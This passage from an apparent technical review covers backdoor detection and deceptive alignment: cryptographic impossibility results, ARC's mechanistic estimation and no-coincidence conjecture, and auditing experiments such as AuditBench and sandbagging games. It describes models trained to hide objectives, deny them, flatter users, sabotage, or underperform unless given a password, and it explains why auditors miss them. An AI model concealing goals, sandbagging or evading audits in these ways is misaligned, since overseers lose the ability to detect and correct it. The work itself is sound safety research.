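This defence takes about as long as running the tree once and needs no other inputs. By contrast, when Christiano and colleagues wrote, they knew of no efficient algorithm for learning these trees from uniformly random examples. Algorithms that choose their own inputs can learn the trees efficiently, but they generally need to run the tree at least as many times as there are input bits.

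They call a defence "mechanistic" if, like this one, it uses the way a function arrives at its output. One might try something similar on logical formulas by rejecting any input that gives a gate an unusual combination of values. *Training Trace Priors* relied on a related idea when it penalised gates that hardly ever change during training. But Thomas Read found a formula on which this fails. With four variables, and writing "and" as multiplication, it is

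((x₁ or x₄x₂)x₂ or x₄x₃)x₃.

This formula agrees with x₄x₃ on every input except 1110. The same pattern works for n variables, where it differs from a simple formula on only one input in 2^n. Yet on random inputs every gate receives each combination of values at least one time in eight, so no gate looks suspicious on the trigger. Multiplying out the brackets gives

x₁x₂x₃ or x₄x₃,

where the part that causes the difference is plain to see. A mechanistic defence might therefore have to rewrite a formula before checking it. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether polynomial-size formulas are efficiently defendable at all.

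### How far the analogy with deception goes

Christiano and colleagues studied backdoors because they resemble deceptive alignment. In the analogy, D is the training distribution, f is a cooperative model, f* is a deceptive one, and x* is an input on which f* stops cooperating. A companion post, the Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, argues that ε should be small compared with 1/d. For neural networks, d is similar to the number of parameters. If the number of training examples is also similar, a model that misbehaved on a fraction 1/d of inputs would misbehave about once during training. If it misbehaved much more often, training would probably remove the behaviour. Deceptive models therefore seem to fall in the range where an unlimited defender wins.

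But the defence relies heavily on the trigger being random. In the example above, the new functions err on 0.05 per cent of inputs on average, and this figure applies to x* only because x* is drawn at random. If the trigger were one of the inputs on which the new functions tend to err, all 2,000 votes could be wrong. A deceptive model's trigger depends on its reasoning, and might be evidence that nobody can modify the model any more. Such evidence may never appear in training, in which case the model's outputs on training inputs would give little information about what an honest model would do on the trigger.

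The Alignment Research Center's second doubt is that training a new model may produce deception again, for the same reasons it arose the first time. Other ways of finding a more "normal" model nearby could have the same problem, because planning towards a goal is a general strategy that many such methods may favour. In its post, the center concludes that distillation with ensembling probably exploits a flaw in the analogy.

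The impossibility theorem for circuits doesn't directly apply to ordinary training either, because it assumes an attacker who builds f* with a secret key, and ordinary training has neither. Christiano and colleagues think training is unlikely to produce such a precise construction. They find it much more plausible that a trained network would be obfuscated in an informal sense, since researchers still struggle to understand how networks work. A defender with the attacker's key could easily find the trigger, and Christiano and colleagues hope a record of training might help in a similar way.

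They also suggest changing the game to fit deception better. For example, the attacker might be allowed to choose as the trigger any input that meets a condition that takes a lot of computation to check, or might have only limited computing power. Condition-based triggers would be closer to Christiano's RSA-2048 example, in which the program waits for the factors of a published number.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has hoped for a more general mechanistic defence, called mechanistic anomaly detection, that would detect when a model's output looks good for the wrong reasons. According to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's personal account, nobody has managed to turn this idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and ARC has mostly deprioritized work on it.

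### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Some methods remove a backdoor without detecting it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares them to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see them, an analogy it credits to Or Zamir. In the paper's example, a tax authority buys a model to screen tax returns for fraud. The model is 90 per cent accurate, but its developer has arranged that a small change to the address on a return, such as a particular abbreviation of "Street", gets any return approved. The authority can't find these changes, so it needs a way of using the model that makes them ineffective.

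The basic idea comes from work in the 1980s on programs that correct their own errors. Alam and Saalmann (2026), in *Backdoors in ML*, notes from a lecture by one of the method's inventors, explain a version for polynomials. Suppose that the right answer is a quadratic polynomial f in many variables, calculated modulo a large prime, and that the suspect program is wrong on one input in 1,000. Someone wants to know f(x*), where x* may be a trigger. They pick a random vector b and run the program on x* + b, x* + 2b and x* + 3b. Along this line f is a quadratic in one variable, so

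f(x*) = 3f(x* + b) − 3f(x* + 2b) + f(x* + 3b).

The procedure never runs the program on x* itself. Each of the three inputs is uniformly random on its own, so the program gets all three right with probability at least 99.7 per cent. Repeating the procedure makes an error even less likely.

Unlike distillation with ensembling, this method works for every trigger, including one chosen by an attacker. If a program processes each input separately, the method would also work when the program acts only on evidence that nobody is checking it, because the program would receive only ordinary random inputs.

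The method is harder to apply to real numbers. Nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional ball is near its surface, so evenly spaced points on a line through the centre don't look like typical points of the ball. Goldwasser and colleagues found a way to choose points on a line so that each is individually uniformly distributed. If the right answers are close to a linear function of n variables, and the suspect model is accurate to within δ/(20n) on most inputs, their basic method gives answers accurate to within δ on every input. For 1,000 variables, a model accurate to within 0.00005 on most inputs would yield answers accurate to within 1 on every input. The number of model runs doesn't depend on n, while learning a linear function from scratch takes a number of examples at least proportional to n.

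They have a similar method for polynomials. For another class, which includes functions that depend on only a few input bits, they can replace the whole model with a clean one.

The guarantee is that the answers are accurate on average and essentially those of a "canonical" clean model, which doesn't depend on the suspect one. Individual answers can still be wrong. In the basic linear method, an attacker can control where an answer falls within the margin of δ. A refined version removes any systematic bias if the noise in the true data is harmless.

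The setting differs from Christiano and colleagues' game in several ways:

| | Detection game | Removal without detection |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the input? | Chance | The attacker |
| Who chooses the distribution of inputs and the right answers? | The attacker | Nature |
| What can the defender use? | The code, and the suspect function's outputs | The suspect model's outputs and, in some methods, correctly labelled examples |
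| What must the defender produce? | A verdict on the input | An answer that the backdoor can't influence |

The defender can check a model's average accuracy on a few correctly labelled examples, but must assume that the right answers have a suitable structure. Goldwasser and colleagues show that no such method can work for every distribution of data. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) describes an earlier defence that also protects a model while it runs. This defence averages the model's outputs over small random changes to the input, which assumes that nearby inputs should usually get the same answer. An attacker can defeat this by corrupting every input near the target.

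It is unclear whether anything like the polynomial method could work for a program that writes text or computer code. Such a method would have to turn a question into several random-looking questions whose answers determine the answer to the original. Alam and Saalmann list as an open question whether natural language has any useful structure of this kind.

### When many answers are right

If each input has only one right answer, an examiner with a trustworthy second answer can detect errors by comparing it with the program's answer. Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, proved a version of this for attacks on honestly trained models. In their setting, an attacker studies a model and sends it an input meant to make it fail. A detection defence must flag the input if the model's answer is wrong, while a mitigation defence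 may give a better answer instead. Neither may flag many ordinary inputs. For classification tasks, a successful defence of one kind exists exactly when a successful defence of the other kind does.

The comparison fails when there are many right answers. Two good essays on the same subject will almost never be identical, so a detector that flagged every difference would flag nearly every essay. This is also a problem for distillation with ensembling, which Christiano and colleagues analyse only for one-bit outputs. The Alignment Research Center suggests reading longer outputs one bit at a time, and doubts that the restriction to one-bit outputs makes a fundamental difference. But the new functions would then have to predict the suspect program's exact wording, which is much harder than writing an acceptable answer.

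Gluch and Goldwasser constructed a task with many right answers for which mitigation succeeds and detection is impossible. The proof assumes several cryptographic tools, including encryption that allows computation on encrypted data. The questions have levels of difficulty, and answering one at level k takes about k training examples. Roughly, every valid answer to a question at level k is also a question at level k + √k or higher. An attacker can therefore feed the model's answers back to it as new questions until it fails. For a model trained on 10,000 examples, this takes a few hundred rounds, ignoring constants.

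Encryption hides the difficulty level of some questions, so a detector can't tell whether the attacker's question is too hard for the model, even with any polynomial number of extra examples. A mitigator can answer the question without knowing this. The model's own answers led to the question, so it can't be far beyond the model's abilities, and about 100 fresh examples are enough to answer it, again ignoring constants.

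A 2026 revision of the paper, retitled *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, proves a similar result for computing time. It describes a task on which an attacker can fool every fixed model from a training process of size S, provided the model takes little enough computation to run. A defender who uses about √S more computation after seeing the input can still answer correctly. The revision also uses ordinary public-key encryption to construct a classification task on which both kinds of defence fail. No efficient defender can tell the attacker's inputs from natural ones or work out the right label.

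These results are about mistakes made by honestly trained models, not concealed goals. Gluch and Goldwasser note that if the trainer may have planted a backdoor, it is no longer clear that detection and mitigation are equivalent, even for classification.

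## Do training records, explanations or proofs make detection easier?

A deceptive program P_y is hard to recognise only for someone who doesn't know where the stored string y came from. Anyone who has the seed can run the generator on it, get y, and know that the program has a trigger. Similarly, a sampler for any other family turns random bits into a program, so anyone who has those bits can rerun the sampler and see which kind of program it was drawing.

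### What could serve as a key to a trained program?

A trained program's training record (the data, the starting parameters and the random choices at each step) is the closest thing to the sampler's random bits. With a complete record, an examiner can repeat the training and get the same program. But nobody labels a training run "honest" or "deceptive" in advance, so the examiner still has to work out from the record which kind of program the run produced.

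A complete record can also be useless. In the hard family built from a one-way permutation f, each program stores f(x), a random string r and a bit b, and it is deceptive exactly when b is the correct parity bit for x and r. If a sampler starts by picking x, its record contains x, which is the key. Another sampler could instead pick a random string z and store it in place of f(x), along with a random r and b. Because f is a permutation, z equals f(x) for exactly one x, so half of these programs are deceptive, just as before. This sampler's complete record is z, r and b, which the program already contains, so no efficient examiner, including the person who ran the sampler, can do noticeably better than a coin flip.

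Whether a record works as a key therefore depends on how the process arrived at the program. There is no obvious reason why ordinary training would insert a condition that nobody knows how to meet. If training produces a deceptive program because the program has learned to plan, the record contains the steps by which it learned.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is counting on access to the training process to make detection easier. In a personal account of ARC's work, one of its researchers explains that if obfuscation hid a model's workings, analysing the finished weights would be hopeless in the worst case. ARC therefore plans to watch training and add each new structure to an explanation of the model as it appears. If the model learned that a chemical makes refrigerators work better but ruins the ozone layer, the explanation would include that fact too, so the examiner would know everything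 the model has learned.

Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives a more formal version, called "train and explain". A training algorithm T turns a random seed s into parameters θ. The claim is that for every T there is an algorithm E that turns the same seed into an explanation π, and takes at most a constant factor longer than T. An estimator then receives θ, π, a random context c and a tolerance ε, and estimates the model's average output in that context. (Without the context, the explanation could contain the answer.) The estimator may take as long as 1/ε² runs of the model. On average, its squared error must be at most ε² times the variance of the outputs, the same as from averaging 1/ε² random samples.

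The estimator must also be "mechanistic", a word ARC can't yet define exactly. Roughly, it must not assume that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose a crude analysis suggests that a model's average output is 0, but 100 random n-bit inputs all give 1. Sampling would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator with no other information would estimate it as 100/2^n, because the test results alone give it no basis for changing its estimate for the other inputs.

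An estimator that only matches the accuracy of sampling would not expose a rare trigger. If a program outputs 1 on one input in 2^128 and 0 on the rest, the variance of its output is about 2^−128, so an estimator that always answers zero is accurate enough until its budget reaches about 2^128 runs. ARC hopes that a mechanistic estimator that never does worse than sampling will do far better on trained models, because they have so much structure. For example, suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with probability one in a million. Someone who knows this can estimate each probability separately and multiply them, which takes about three million samples, whereas observing the catastrophe directly would take about 10^18.

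So far this works for untrained networks. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), reports estimates that clearly beat random sampling on wide networks with random weights. The method passes an approximate probability distribution from layer to layer without running the network on any particular input. ARC is still working on trained networks. According to the personal account, the researchers don't yet fully understand even one non-trivial case of finding and using such structure, and continued failure would be a bad sign.

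### Is there a short digest of training?

A model's training history can be far longer than the model itself. Eric Neyman, a researcher at ARC, asked whether a short digest of the history would help an examiner as much as the full history. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson states the question in *Theory and AI Alignment* as follows.

Let f be an efficient function from m-bit strings to n-bit strings, with m = n². Here x represents the history and f(x) the model, so a model of a million bits would have a history of a trillion bits. An efficient algorithm may be able to compute a property of the model from x even when computing it from f(x) alone is infeasible. Is there always an efficient function g, with an output of only O(n) bits, such that every property of the model that can be computed efficiently from x can also be computed efficiently from g(x)?

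If the history contains the seed of a program P_y, the digest can simply be the seed. The general question is open, but Aaronson has a possible counterexample based on RSA encryption. Let N be the product of two large primes p and q, let b be a fixed number, and let

f(x) = b^x mod N.

If another number c equals b^k for some k, then c^x = (b^x)^k, so c^x mod N depends only on f(x). Someone who has x can easily compute c^x mod N by repeated squaring, but someone who has only f(x) and doesn't know k has no obvious way to compute it.

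The remainder when x is divided by φ(N) = (p − 1)(q − 1) is a good digest, because raising any number that shares no factor with N to the power φ(N) gives 1 mod N. For example, if N = 15, then φ(N) = 8. If x = 1,003, the remainder is 3, so 2^1003 mod 15 is 2³ = 8, and 8^1003 mod 15 is 8³ mod 15 = 2.

Anyone who could compute this digest from x and N, without knowing p and q, could break RSA. Subtracting the remainder from x leaves a multiple of φ(N), here 1,000, and an efficient algorithm can factor N given any such multiple. Aaronson sees no way to compute any other short digest that works for every c, though he hasn't proved that there is none. The example would fail against a large quantum computer, which could factor N.

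Geoffroy Couteau, a reader of Aaronson's post, suggested a version that might withstand quantum computers, using encryption that allows computation on encrypted data. Aaronson liked it but objected that somebody has to choose a secret key and then withhold it. He asked why the training history in machine learning wouldn't include that step. The RSA example avoids this problem because one can pick a large random N without anyone learning its factors.

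If short digests always exist, a developer could give an auditor a file a few times the size of the model instead of the whole training history. Otherwise, the auditor may have to keep the whole history or observe training as it happens. ARC's explanations would be limited digests, since they only have to cover questions about average outputs in random contexts.

### Does every rare property have an explanation?

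ARC's plan also assumes that there is an explanation to find. The mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. *A computational no-coincidence principle*, Neyman's post for ARC, turns this into a conjecture about circuits.

The circuits map 3n bits to 3n bits and are reversible, meaning every gate can be undone. Such a circuit is *zero-avoiding* if no input ending in n zeros gives an output that also ends in n zeros. A random circuit is very unlikely to have this property. With n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and each has roughly a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that does too, so we would expect about 1,000 such cases. If the circuit behaved like a random permutation, the probability of there being none would be about e^(−2^n), or around one in 10^445 for n = 10.

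Some circuits are zero-avoiding for a plain reason. For instance, a circuit that flips every bit turns final zeros into ones. The conjecture is that there is always a reason of some kind and that one can write it down briefly. More exactly, there is an efficient verifier V that takes a circuit C and a string of advice π, such that

- for every zero-avoiding C, some π of polynomial length makes V accept;
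- for 99 per cent of random circuits C, no π makes V accept.

ARC first considered circuits that output 1 on every input, but a verifier could check that property well enough by trying a few random inputs, with no advice. Zero-avoidance is harder to test because only about one in 2^n of the relevant inputs violates it in a typical random circuit.

If the conjecture required 100 per cent instead of 99, it would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which means that "no" answers to problems in NP always have short proofs too. Any formula can be turned into a reversible circuit on three n-bit blocks, x, y and z, that leaves z alone if x satisfies the formula and flips every bit of z otherwise. This circuit is zero-avoiding exactly when nothing satisfies the formula, so an infallible verifier would mean that every unsatisfiable formula has a short proof of unsatisfiability. Few complexity theorists think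 such proofs always exist.

The conjecture's verifier, V, can accept circuits that aren't zero-avoiding. Consider a circuit that leaves its first n bits alone and scrambles the other 2n at random. It has about a 37 per cent chance of being zero-avoiding. ARC expects that V would have to accept any such circuit once the n untouched bits are pointed out, including the 63 per cent that aren't zero-avoiding. If inputs that break the property are like triggers, an accepted explanation makes it plausible that a program has no triggers but doesn't prove it.

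The conjecture also does not imply that anyone can find the advice. If someone obfuscates a circuit that is zero-avoiding for a plain reason, the advice could be the original circuit and the obfuscator's random bits. This advice is a key in the sense used above, and an examiner who has only the obfuscated circuit may have no feasible way to recover it.

Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, argue that if the conjecture is true and has an accurate verifier, that would be evidence that rare behaviour comes with detectable structure. If the conjecture is false, they think inscrutable circuits may be common and we should expect them inside AI models. Aaronson leans towards thinking it is false, and suspects that circuits with such unlikely properties may, by default, have them for completely inscrutable reasons.

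The conjecture will be hard to settle. If NP = coNP, it is true, so disproving it would also prove that P ≠ NP. ARC thinks that if the conjecture is true, the standard axioms of mathematics probably can't prove it, since nobody could rule out that some circuit is zero-avoiding by chance. According to a note added to a reposted copy of *A computational no-coincidence principle*, ARC formulated the conjecture in 2023 and hasn't worked on it directly for a while, though ARC's confidence in its overall agenda partly depends on it.

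*Amplifying the computational no-coincidence conjecture* shows that, with an extra assumption, the verifier's error rate can be made as small as one likes. The method translates the question "does V wrongly accept C?" into a new circuit, which is zero-avoiding exactly when the answer is no, and requires advice for the new circuit too. If each round removes a tenth of the errors, 44 rounds reduce the error rate from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent. But if each translation squares the circuit's size, those 44 rounds multiply the exponent in the running time by about 18 trillion. The post's author suspects that the conjecture is false.

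Dunbar and Aaronson worked out which random neural networks the conjecture makes sense for. In their version, the unlikely property is that no input in a given set makes all the outputs negative. This is a surprising coincidence only if the network's outputs on different inputs are almost independent. They proved that, for networks much wider than they are deep, this holds exactly when the function each neuron applies is nonlinear and averages zero on normally distributed inputs. The popular ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, has a positive average. Two unrelated inputs have a correlation of about 0.32 after passing through it once, and the correlation approaches 1 with more layers. Subtracting ReLU's average, 1/√(2π) or about 0.4, from the function fixes the problem.

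### Honest programs can come with proofs

An examiner who can't tell honest programs from deceptive ones by their code can still ask for a proof that a program is honest. In the permutation family, a developer can make a program with no trigger by picking x and storing the wrong parity bit. If the developer publishes x, anyone can check that f(x) matches the stored string, compute the parity and see that the stored bit is wrong. No deceptive program in the family can have such a certificate, because only one x matches the stored string. Checking the certificate takes one evaluation of f, even though no efficient detector can interpret the stored bit without x.

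The examiner can then reject any program without a valid certificate. If developers can certify 60 per cent of honest programs, the examiner will reject all the deceptive programs and 40 per cent of the honest ones. This gives the examiner an advantage of 0.6, compared with almost none from examining the code alone.

If inputs can be of any length, a checker that requires a proof of honesty will always refuse some honest programs. If every honest program had a proof, one could decide whether any program is honest by searching for a proof and a trigger at the same time, and this would solve Turing's halting problem. A circuit takes inputs of fixed length, so every honest circuit does have a proof, namely a table of its outputs on all inputs, but the table may be too long to write out. If every honest circuit had a short proof, NP would equal coNP. Developers can reduce the number of honest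 programs refused by writing programs in a form that makes honesty easy to prove. For example, the honest versions of P_y could leave out the branch that pursues another goal.

Proofs about ordinary software can take a great deal of work. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. If an AI writes such a proof, a separate program can check each step, so it doesn't matter much whether anyone trusts the AI.

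The statement that the proof establishes does matter. Unlike "never crashes with a memory error", "has no concealed goal" has no precise definition. A deceptive P_y never needs to make a memory error, so it could come with a valid proof that it won't crash with one. Aaronson raises the same difficulty for proposals in which a weak verifier questions a powerful AI. The theorems behind these proposals require a mathematical statement to verify, and he suggests that formalising "this AI will be nice" may be most of the problem.

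A developer can prove some useful things about a program without defining a goal. They might prove that it never reads the date, or that it gives the same outputs as a slower program that people can read and already trust. The first proof rules out one kind of trigger, and the second rules out all of them, provided the slower program has no concealed goal. But large neural networks usually do jobs that no readable program can do, so an examiner who insisted on a complete proof today would have to refuse nearly all of them.

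### Searching trained models for planted goals

Without a proof, an examiner has to look for evidence, and several experiments have measured how well this works on language models. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit the biases of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams who didn't know the objective then tried to find it, and three succeeded (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026). *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that access to the weights and training data led to success, while the team that could only send messages to the model failed.

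This fits the idea of training records as a key, but a game with four teams is little evidence. The teams that got the data also got the weights, so we can't tell how much each contributed. When Anthropic researchers recreated the model from a different base model, simple methods that used only its outputs again failed to reveal the objective. The researchers did find an internal feature related to reinforcement learning that was active when the model exploited the biases, but they weren't sure that noticing it would have led an auditor to the objective.

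More access doesn't always help. In one experiment, Goyal and colleagues trained small networks to detect lies by four large language models. Access to one layer of a model's internal activity helped a lot, but access to further layers added little. On kinds of lies that weren't in the detectors' training data, extra access sometimes didn't help. The experiment didn't test access to training records.

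AuditBench, a much larger successor to the 2025 game, consists of 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. Sheshadri and colleagues implanted each behaviour by training models either on chats that demonstrate it or on documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to confess, using two methods, one of which explicitly penalised confessions.

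The auditor was an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, which could chat with the model and use one additional tool. After producing 25,000 tokens (word fragments), it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them described the behaviour. It audited each model 16 times with each tool.

| What the agent had | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus many prompts that the model continues as plain text | 58.0% |
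| Chat, plus many prompts for which the model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many prompts with the start of the model's answer already written | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus a change to the model's activity meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools used a varied set of prompts written by another AI. When the agent had to write its own prompts, the same techniques worked no better than chatting. Tools that examined the model's internals helped in some cases, but none did as well overall as those three.

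The model's training mattered as much as the tool. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3 per cent of the time on the easiest group of models, which were trained on documents, and 22.2 per cent on the hardest, which were trained on chats and then penalised for confessing. On the hardest group, the agent did worse with nine of the twelve tools than by chatting alone, and no tool raised its success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points.

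One of the behaviours resembles a trigger, in that the model gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. An agent that could only chat with the model rarely discovered this. But when a tool made the model write the user's side of the conversation, it produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent followed this up and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. Training had left the condition in the model in a form that the right prompt could elicit. A trigger hidden with a secure one-way function would not be exposed this way, because even the program that checks for the trigger doesn't contain it in readable form.

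So the successes don't show that auditors could find a cryptographic trigger. The failures aren't evidence of cryptographic hardness either, because the agent was a small model with a limited budget, and better prompts alone raised its success rate by more than 20 points. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that their models may be unusually easy to audit, since brief training on a single behaviour changes a small, fairly readable part of a network. *The Model Organism Lottery*, by Szablewski, Fornasiere and colleagues, tests whether such training methods make hidden behaviour unrealistically easy to find.

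AuditBench is also limited because all of its models have a hidden behaviour. It measures how often an agent can name that behaviour, not how well the agent can tell deceptive models from honest ones. Two smaller tests did include harmless models. In one, *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an auditing agent identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. However, nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing.

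The other test, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), used models that deliberately do badly on tests of their abilities. In a trial round, one team prepared two such models, which did better when given a password, and three harmless ones. The opposing team had 40 person-hours to tell them apart. For the real game, the first team also gave harmless models odd behaviours as distractions. Jordan and Joseph report in *Auditing games for sandbagging paper* that the team hiding the sandbagging won.

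## What follows if one-way functions do not exist, and how secure is the assumption?

Auditors may miss a concealed goal because their tools are poor, or because cryptography makes the search infeasible. The cryptographic obstacle depends on one-way functions, which nobody has proved to exist. If they do not exist, an auditor with enough labelled examples could learn to recognise deceptive programs from any efficient source, though there might still be programs that nobody can judge.

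### Universal extrapolation

Impagliazzo and Levin (1990) showed in *No Better Ways to Generate Hard NP Instances* that if one-way functions don't exist, a single efficient method can predict the output of almost any efficient process, even an unknown one. They called this universal extrapolation.

Let M_T(x) be the probability that a random program, stopped after T steps, has produced an output that begins with x. We can predict the bit that follows x by comparing M_T(x0) with M_T(x1). If M_T(x1) is nine times M_T(x0), the predicted probability that the next bit is 1 is 90 per cent.

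Anyone who can invert functions can estimate M_T, though computing it exactly may be infeasible. Suppose M_T(x) is 2^−k, meaning that a fraction 2^−k of all programs produce output beginning with x. A random collection of 2^j programs will probably include one of them if j is larger than k, and probably won't if j is much smaller. A random hash function can turn the j-bit strings into such a collection. To search it, the estimator inverts the function that takes a j-bit string and runs the corresponding program. The smallest j for which this search succeeds is usually within 3 of k, which gives M_T(x) to within a factor of eight. A more careful version can make the estimate arbitrarily close.

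Impagliazzo and Levin left out most of the proofs. *Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference* (Hirahara and Nanashima, 2023) supplies them and shows what else becomes learnable. M_T gives each output of a fast process with a d-bit description at least about 2^−d times its true probability, so the predictor's total loss is at most about d bits, however long the sequence is. If d is 1,000 and the sequence has two million symbols, the predicted distribution is within 0.1 of the true one at at least 95 per cent of positions, ignoring constants.

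This doesn't conflict with the proof that no efficient algorithm can approximate the speed prior. That proof builds a sequence on which the predictor fails, but here such a sequence takes more than T steps to generate, so M_T doesn't have to predict it.

Universal extrapolation would make most cryptography impossible. Suppose Alice and Bob share a 128-bit secret, and Eve, who doesn't know it, watches them exchange messages. After about 128,000 messages, again ignoring constants, Eve could imitate Bob's next message to within 0.1 nine times out of ten. Moni Naor and Guy Rothblum showed in 2006 that Eve could do something like this if she knew the algorithms that Alice and Bob use, and Hirahara and Nanashima's method works even if she doesn't.

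### Learning to recognise deceptive programs

An examiner could use the same method to detect deceptive programs, by collecting programs correctly labelled honest or deceptive and predicting the label of the next one. Hirahara and Nanashima show that about s/ε² examples are enough to bring the error rate within ε of the best possible, where s is the length of a description of the process that produced the examples. The best possible error rate here is zero, because no program is both honest and deceptive. If s is 1,000, about ten million labelled programs are enough to bring the error rate down to 1% (ε = 0.01).

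Goldreich's converse already guaranteed a detector for every samplable pair of families, but each pair might need a different detector, and the guaranteed advantage was small. Here a single method works for every pair, and the examiner doesn't need the samplers' code.

The labels can even be unreliable, but the examiner then gets better results by taking the most common of many predictions than by relying on one. If two thirds of the labels for a certain kind of program are "deceptive", a single prediction drawn from the predicted distribution agrees with the next label only 5/9 of the time. The most common prediction agrees 2/3 of the time, which is the best any detector can do.

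*Non-Trivial Zero-Knowledge Implies One-Way Functions* (2026) defines universal extrapolation slightly differently, as taking the output of an efficient process and drawing random choices that could have led to it, with nearly the right probabilities. For a trained program, this would mean reconstructing a plausible training record from the finished weights. The reconstructed record might not be the real one, but if nearly every record that leads to those weights contains evidence of a second goal, it would probably contain such evidence too.

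These methods can fail on some programs. Hirahara and Nanashima's learners take time exponential in the "computational depth" of the secret information behind the data. This depth is roughly how many bits shorter the information's description can get when there is no limit on the time taken to decode it. Deep strings exist, but efficient processes hardly ever produce them. Ignoring constants, a process has at most about a one in a billion chance of producing a string whose depth exceeds log₂ t by 30 bits, where t is a time limit somewhat longer than the process takes.

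The learners also need every function to be easy to invert at all large input lengths. Impagliazzo and Levin point out that the hardest function might be easy to invert at some lengths and exponentially hard at others. As computers improved, people might then alternate between being able to predict everything and being able to keep secrets.

### Three worlds without one-way functions

Some programs could still be hard to check even if one-way functions do not exist. Impagliazzo's *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity* (1995) describes five worlds consistent with what complexity theorists know, and three of them have no one-way functions. He imagines a schoolteacher, Grouse, who wants to humiliate the young Gauss with a problem that Grouse can solve but Gauss can't.

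In Algorithmica, P = NP, or something close to it is true. Gauss can solve any problem whose answer Grouse can check, and an examiner can check any circuit for triggers.

In Heuristica, some problems in NP are hard in the worst case, but all of them are easy on average for every samplable distribution. Hard instances are difficult to find, so the teacher Grouse might need a week to think up a problem that takes his student Gauss more than a day. An examiner could therefore judge nearly all the circuits that any efficient process produces.

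However, the time the examiner needs may depend on how long the process took. Suppose that solving a problem takes twice as long as thinking it up, and that each solution leads to the next problem. The total time then triples with each problem, and after ten problems it is 59,049 times as long as it took to think up the first. Similarly, a long training run that kept adjusting a program in response to a detector might produce a program too hard to examine with much less computing time.

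Choosing the smallest circuit could also go wrong in Heuristica. A method that checks most circuits correctly might fail on the smallest ones, because they are rare and finding them may take exponential time.

Prediction works better in Heuristica than the 2023 results guarantee. Hirahara and Nanashima (2025), in *Complexity-Theoretic Universal Inductive Inference*, assume that an efficient algorithm can approximate time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity on every string. This assumption holds if NP is easy on average for algorithms that may answer "don't know" but are never wrong. They show that an algorithm can then predict any process that runs for t steps, in time polynomial in t, with no exception for deep secrets.

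In Pessiland, some problems in NP are hard on average, but there are no one-way functions. Grouse can easily set problems that Gauss can't solve, but Grouse can't solve them either. If Grouse could generate problems together with their solutions, Gauss could invert the generating process, recover Grouse's random choices and read off the solutions.

A process in Pessiland could therefore produce circuits that no efficient examiner can sort into honest and deceptive ones. This is compatible with Goldreich's converse, which requires samplers that draw each kind separately. In Pessiland, nobody could draw these circuits with correct labels, because the examiner could then learn to sort them.

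Ordinary training is closer to the unlabelled case, so the absence of one-way functions wouldn't by itself make trained programs easy to judge. But if later use often exposed deceptive programs, records of that use would provide labels for a learner.

Nobody has ruled out Pessiland. In *A Sharp Characterization of Pessiland*, Hirahara and Nanashima (2026) study how hard it is to estimate the length of the shortest program that predicts most of a set of labelled examples. They use a parameter ℓ for the amount of advice a sampler needs to produce the examples. Estimating the length to within a factor slightly smaller than ℓ is hard on average exactly when NP is hard on average. Estimating it to within a factor of a constant times ℓ is hard on average exactly when one-way functions exist. The two factors are close, and closing the gap would rule out Pessiland. They think this needs new ideas,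 because their hardness proof relies on a result that is already close to the best possible under a standard assumption.

One-way functions exist in the other two worlds, Minicrypt and Cryptomania, and so do families of programs that no efficient detector can tell apart. Public-key encryption, which lets strangers exchange secrets over an open channel, is possible only in Cryptomania.

### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

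Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the satisfiability problem for formulas whose clauses have three variables each, and holds that there is a constant c > 0 such that every algorithm for it takes at least 2^(cn) steps on formulas with n variables. OpenAI refuted it in October 2026, and Anthropic released its own refutation soon afterwards. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm for formulas with n variables, m clauses and at most k variables per clause, for any fixed k:

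(n + m)^O(1) · 2^O(n·log log n/√(log n)).

The algorithm also counts the satisfying assignments. If we ignore constants and use base-2 logarithms, the exponent in its running time is exactly n at n = 65,536 variables, so it is no faster than trying every assignment. The exponent falls to n/2 only at n = 2^256, or about 10^77 variables. *Implications of Sub-Exponential Counting for Quantum Advantage* (2026) describes the new algorithms as unlikely to be practical.

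A one-way function only has to take more than polynomial time to invert, not exponential time, and the new algorithm's running time grows far faster than any polynomial.

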